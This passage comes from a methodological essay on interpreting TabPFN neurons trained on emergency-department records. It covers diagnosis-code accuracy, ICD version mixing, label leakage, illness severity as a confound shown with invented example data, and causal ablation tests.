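Coding accuracy also varies between the concepts in the two TabPFN papers. For endocrine and metabolic diseases, the ICD chapter that contains obesity, the codes captured between 18.4% and 93.6% of true cases across the middle half of seven studies. Campbell and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which codes for depression and anxiety were less often correct than codes for psychosis, so "mental disorders" combines labels of different quality. They excluded codes for symptoms and signs, so their figures don't cover cardiogenic shock (R570).

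Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, checked emergency-department codes directly. Two reviewers read the records of 300 visits to four hospitals in Tasmania and agreed fully on 208 visits. For those 208, 66.8% of the codes were correct and 73.6% were specific enough for research. Clinicians had assigned these codes during their shifts. Tran and colleagues cite Canadian figures of 82.2% to 86.5% for trained coders, which are probably a better guide to the Boston data.

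Errors matter more if they depend on how ill the patient is. In Tasmania, 58.3% of codes were correct for patients in the second most urgent triage category and 72.4% for those in the fourth. These groups had only 36 and 87 patients, so the difference could easily be chance, but it is worth checking whether errors depend on severity in any set of codes. Suppose coders record obesity for half of the obese patients who are severely ill and for a tenth of the others. If a third of all obese patients are severely ill, the severely ill patients will make up 71% of those with the code. A probe for "obesity" could then score higher by detecting severe illness.

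Transport accidents are recorded with "external cause" codes, which describe how an injury happened. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026) states that these codes can never be the main diagnosis, and that reporting them is voluntary unless a state or an insurer requires it. The rules in force between 2011 and 2019 may have differed in detail, but some crash victims probably have a code for a broken rib and none for the crash. Campbell and colleagues' review included no studies of external cause codes, although *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes* covers injury codes separately.

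The letter V may have more than one meaning, because the database mixes the ninth and tenth versions of the ICD. V stands for transport accidents only in the tenth. In the American edition of the ninth, V codes cover matters such as a personal history of disease or long-term use of a medicine. Neither TabPFN paper explains how the two versions were handled.

The total of 24 letters suggests that Knauer and Rodner removed or converted most of the older codes, since nearly all of those begin with a digit. However, a filter that kept every code beginning with a letter would also have kept the old V codes. The three "transport accident" neurons would then partly reflect patients with long medical histories. The input most closely related to each of these neurons is a count of recent hospital use, but this is weak evidence because the same is true of the neuron for congenital malformations. A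 count of V codes by version would show whether the old ones remained in the data.

### Inputs that already contain the diagnosis

Xie and colleagues also used diagnosis codes to build some of the network's inputs. They took the codes from each patient's hospital admissions over a period such as the previous five years and converted them into two standard lists of long-term illnesses, which together include heart failure, obesity, depression and psychosis. A patient whose record showed heart failure last year is likely to get the code again, so a neuron that only copies the old entry will match the new label quite well.

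By the earlier checklist, heart failure and obesity are doubtful as higher-order concepts for this network, because a single input feature largely settles whether each one applies. The lists have no entry for transport accidents or congenital malformations, so ConceptTracer's examples are more exposed to this problem than the January ones, even though they look more medically sensible.

Researchers can compute the mutual information between the old entry and the new label, then check whether the neuron's activation shares more information with that label. They can also restrict the analysis to patients with no earlier record of the disease. A neuron that still picks out heart failure among those patients must be using other inputs, such as oxygen saturation and age.

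### Illness severity as a confound

Every neuron in the January table is most closely related to a count of earlier visits or admissions. One, neuron 49, is also related to the Emergency Severity Index, a rating from 1 (most urgent) to 5 that a nurse assigns at triage. Knauer and Rodner suggest that this neuron may combine high urgency, low oxygen and other features into signs of a chest injury from a transport accident, which typically requires admission. That is possible, but recent hospitalisations are not a sign of a transport accident, and the same inputs would fit a neuron that tracks how ill the patient is.

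Mutual information also doesn't distinguish a neuron that is more active for crash victims from one that is less active. If people injured in crashes tend to be healthier than other patients, a neuron that responds to general illness could have high mutual information with the crash label because it is less active for crash victims.

Any network that does well on these tasks should carry information about severity. In Xie and colleagues' data, 58% of admitted patients had a severity rating of 1 or 2, compared with 22% of those sent home and 88% of those with a critical outcome. The rating alone predicted admission with an AUROC of 0.71 and critical outcomes with an AUROC of 0.80. Patients with critical outcomes were also more likely to have cancer, irregular heartbeats and several other long-term illnesses, so severity correlates with many diagnosis codes.

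Shuffling the labels can't rule out severity. The invented numbers below describe 1,000 visits and two neurons, each either active or inactive on a visit. Neuron A responds only to severity, while Neuron B responds to heart failure in the same way at both levels of severity.

| Severity | Heart-failure code | Visits | Neuron A active | Neuron B active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 100 | 80 (80%) | 66 (66%) |
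| Severe | No | 300 | 240 (80%) | 122 (41%) |
| Mild | Yes | 30 | 6 (20%) | 20 (67%) |
| Mild | No | 570 | 114 (20%) | 232 (41%) |
| All | Yes | 130 | 86 (66%) | 86 (66%) |
| All | No | 870 | 354 (41%) | 354 (41%) |

The neurons in the two bottom rows are identical, so they have the same mutual information with heart failure and the same saliency in ConceptTracer. Both are active 25 percentage points more often when the code is present. If we shuffle the codes among all 1,000 visits, only about one shuffle in a hundred will produce a gap of more than 12 points, so both neurons are significant under the permutation test. Like the random-label control described earlier, shuffling breaks the code's link to severity as well as its link to the neurons.

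Comparing patients of similar severity separates the two neurons. The method adapts the earlier control that shuffled envy labels separately among long and short stories:

1. Group the visits by severity rating.
2. Compute the neuron's mutual information with the code inside each group, and average the results in proportion to group size.
3. Shuffle the codes only within each group and recompute the average.
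4. Repeat this many times, each time recording the highest average among all the neuron-concept pairs in the search.
5. Accept a pair only if its real average exceeds nearly all of these recorded values.

Neuron A's mutual information falls from 0.021 bits to zero, while Neuron B's falls only to 0.020. Recording the highest value in step 4 corrects for searching thousands of pairs.

Five ratings are a coarse measure of severity, however. More than half of all visits are rated 3, and those patients still differ in how ill they are. Researchers could form finer groups by also using the number of recent admissions, but eventually the groups would be too small to contain cases of the disease. The test can also be too strict, because heart failure itself makes people severely ill. Holding severity fixed removes the part of a neuron's association with heart failure that comes from severity, so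 a neuron that fails the test may still carry some information about heart failure.

An easier first step is to add severity to table B as a concept, coded 1 for ratings of 1 or 2. If the list contains only diagnoses, the best label a severity neuron can get is a disease. In the invented data, Neuron A has 0.27 bits of mutual information with severity, about twelve times as much as with heart failure, so severity would clearly be the better label.

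### From one table to another

Even a neuron that passed these tests might play the same role in only one table. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) probed TabPFN on simple arithmetic such as a × b + c. Probes recovered the intermediate result a × b from the middle layers, but the network did not seem to have a fixed, universal encoding for the coefficients. Simple arithmetic is very different from hospital records, but if diagnoses also lack a fixed encoding, neuron 49 could track one property when the task is predicting admission and another when the task is predicting death.

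The January results are compatible with this. Transport accidents was the top-scoring concept in three tasks, each time with a different neuron in a different layer. But Knauer and Rodner reported only one pair per task, so neuron 49 may also have scored well in the other two. Its rank for transport accidents in all four tasks would show whether the name still fits it in the other tasks.

Both papers also report only correlations. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (June 2026) appears to be the first study to test causally which components of a tabular network carry out particular computations. Researchers could test neuron 49 in the same way. They could replace its activation with its average value and compare the change in predicted admission for crash victims with the change for equally ill patients who had not been in a crash. If both groups' predictions changed by the same amount,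 "transport accidents" would be the wrong name for what the neuron contributes.
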